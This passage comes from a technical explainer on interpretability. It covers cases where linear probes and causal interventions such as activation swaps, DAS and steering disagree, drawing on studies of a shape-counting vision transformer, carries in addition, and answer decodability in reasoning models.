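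These large angles don't explain the failure on their own, because Galeone and colleagues found similar angles where steering worked. In their study, one direction both detected and controlled whether the model put formatting marks around its output, yet it was nearly perpendicular to the direction between the average states for the two formats. The 84.7-degree angle between the OLS and DAS directions in the birth-year study is therefore informative only together with the failed swaps.

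The network's gradients can give a more specific explanation. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how a small step along a direction changes the total probability of the words that express a concept. They write this change as the product of three factors:

- **Capacity:** how much the step changes the model's output scores for all words.
- **Responsiveness:** how much room the concept's words have to gain probability in this context.
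- **Alignment:** how closely the changes in the scores match the concept's words.

In the original two-number network, (0, 1) has no capacity. In experiments with 50 concepts in four language models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. Responsiveness is one reason to measure effects in log odds. If a context makes both "is" and "are" very unlikely, their probabilities hardly change even when the ratio between them does.

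Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to 128 high-capacity directions. Median steering scores rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes had evidently put weight on directions that hardly affect the later layers. The best direction for a concept also varied greatly between contexts, so an edit that fails on one set of sentences may work on another.

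### When a swap works but a probe finds little

A probe can also do poorly at a site where a swap has a clear effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes in an image. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each as a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the patches and supplies the answer.

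Suppose the source image contains shapes A and B, and the base image contains only A. The patch with A looks the same in both, but in the middle layers, replacing the base image's state at A with the source's changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes recovered the count poorly from such patches in these layers. Their accuracy rose above 90% in the final layers, where swaps at A no longer had any effect. At the CLS token, probes reached about 90% by the middle layers, but swaps changed the answer only in the final layers.

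Two of these mismatches probably result from the order of the computation. By the final layers, the CLS token may already have received the relevant information from the patches, so changing a patch would no longer affect the output. In the middle layers, the patches may still be adding information to the CLS token, which would override a value swapped in there. Single-layer edits to Othello-GPT failed for a similar reason. Repeating both tests at every layer, as in step 5, makes this visible.

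The middle-layer patches are harder to explain. Huang and Chang suggest that these states contain only weak traces of the total count, which attention then uses. Results with more shapes support a simpler possibility, that the state encodes only the presence of another shape somewhere. In one test, the source image had three shapes and the base image had one. If the state at the shared shape encoded the total, the swap should have produced an answer of 3, but it never produced more than 2. If the state encodes only the presence of another shape, the probe and the swap don't really conflict, because the probe had to recover the exact count, whereas the first swap could succeed without it.

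*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) raises a similar question. In the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-8B, one direction affected the output much more than any of 100 random directions did. But it distinguished two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. The tasks differ so much in wording that almost any direction separates them. The influential direction may control something other than the kind of task, so its low accuracy doesn't show that it carries no usable information.

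### Carries in addition

Sometimes a probe succeeds but every intervention fails. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested whether Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, uses carries when it writes out an addition step by step. Dalton compared the model after supervised training on example answers with the final version, which was trained further, including with reinforcement learning.

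In each test problem, a carry changes a single digit. In a shorter example, swapping the carry from 28 + 37 into 24 + 31 should change the answer from 55 to 65.

| Test | Site | Supervised version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the carry (57% by always choosing the commoner value) | End of the prompt, average over layers | 71% | 74% |
| Probe edit, effect beyond that of random edits | Layers 16 and 24, three positions | 0.004 | −0.002 |
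| Boundless DAS, predicted answers | Layer 7, just before the column | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Whole-state swap, predicted answers | Layer 27, the eight tokens before the column | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The probe edit moved the component along the probe's direction to its average value for problems with the opposite carry, so the edit size matched real inputs. The random edits were the same size. Boundless DAS selected about half of the state's 4,096 dimensions and still failed. It did no better on the pairs Dalton used to choose among training runs, scoring 3.1% and 9.4%. Its accuracy on the 1,024 training pairs would show whether it found nothing or learned something that did not generalize to other problems.

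We can't tell from these results what went wrong, because no two interventions were made at the same site. The whole-state swap at layer 27 may have come too late, and the DAS swap at layer 7 too early. We also can't compare the failures with a success, because no intervention succeeded at any site.

The probe edit was a weak test. Each probe had 4,096 activations as input but at most 192 training problems, so its direction may be mostly noise. Dalton also edited states two-thirds of the way through the written calculation, where the probes scored 57% and 61%, little or no better than always choosing the more common value. The average effect in the table includes those edits.

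Dalton thinks the model may spread the carry over several tokens or layers, or encode it nonlinearly. The interventions may also have used the wrong sites, or the model may not compute with carries at all. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, every method also did poorly on carries in other language models.

Another possibility is that the model rereads earlier results from its own text. Dalton took ten problems that both versions could solve without any working and gave them complete written calculations that ended in a wrong answer. The supervised version repeated the wrong answer every time, and the final version seven times. If the answer depends this heavily on the text, replacing the states of eight tokens may not be enough to change it.

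There is one hint that the swaps had an effect. In 15 pairs of calculations that the model had written freely, whole-state swaps raised the log odds of the predicted digit by 0.2 to 0.4, but raised the preference for the complete predicted answer by at most 0.13. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the sample is small and the main test had failed.

A useful next experiment would swap the states at every position of one layer, which is guaranteed to reproduce the source answer. It would then restore positions to their base values, one group at a time, until the effect disappears. All three interventions could then be applied at the positions that matter.

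### A steering method that failed its own check

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) stopped a comparison at step 1. They studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A probe that can predict the answer partway through may only be detecting the word that the model is about to write, so its success doesn't show that the model has already decided.

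To tell these explanations apart, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate the text would mention and another to predict the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, just before the text first mentioned a wrong candidate, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against a chance level of 18.6%. This pattern is not general, since with another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to predict than the next mention.

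Han and colleagues then tried to change what the model wrote by moving its layer-20 states along the probe's gradient. As a check, they applied this edit at the point where the model states its answer, aiming to make it state a different candidate. None of the 400 answers changed. The edit did affect the network, since it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases when applied at positions before a wrong candidate. They had decided in advance that a failed check would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

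Replacing the whole state just before a mention of one candidate with the state just before a mention of another candidate in the same text made the model name the other candidate in 70% of cases. The rate was 8.6% when the new state came from a random position. A state from another mention of the original candidate left 98.2% of the mentions unchanged, so the effect depended on which candidate the state belonged to.

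Han and colleagues reject this comparison as evidence that the model uses information the probe misses, because nothing showed that the steering method could change an answer. They mention several untested explanations, including a nonlinear encoding, unnatural states, and a probe that captures only part of what the model uses. They also note that the swap's success is roughly what one would expect, since the state just before a word has to contain what the later layers need to produce it. The swaps changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention.

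Han and colleagues were equally strict about probes. In a later comparison, some probes for the next mention had a higher loss at the end of training than at the beginning. They reported no accuracy for those probes, because a probe's failure to train isn't evidence that the information is missing.

An intermediate experiment could narrow down the explanations. The probe reads the state along only four directions, so an experimenter could swap just those four components between the same pairs of positions. If the model then named the other candidate, the directions would be adequate, and the gradient edit would have failed because of its values or its size. If the model kept naming the original candidate while the whole-state swap still worked, the probe's directions would be missing something that the later layers use.
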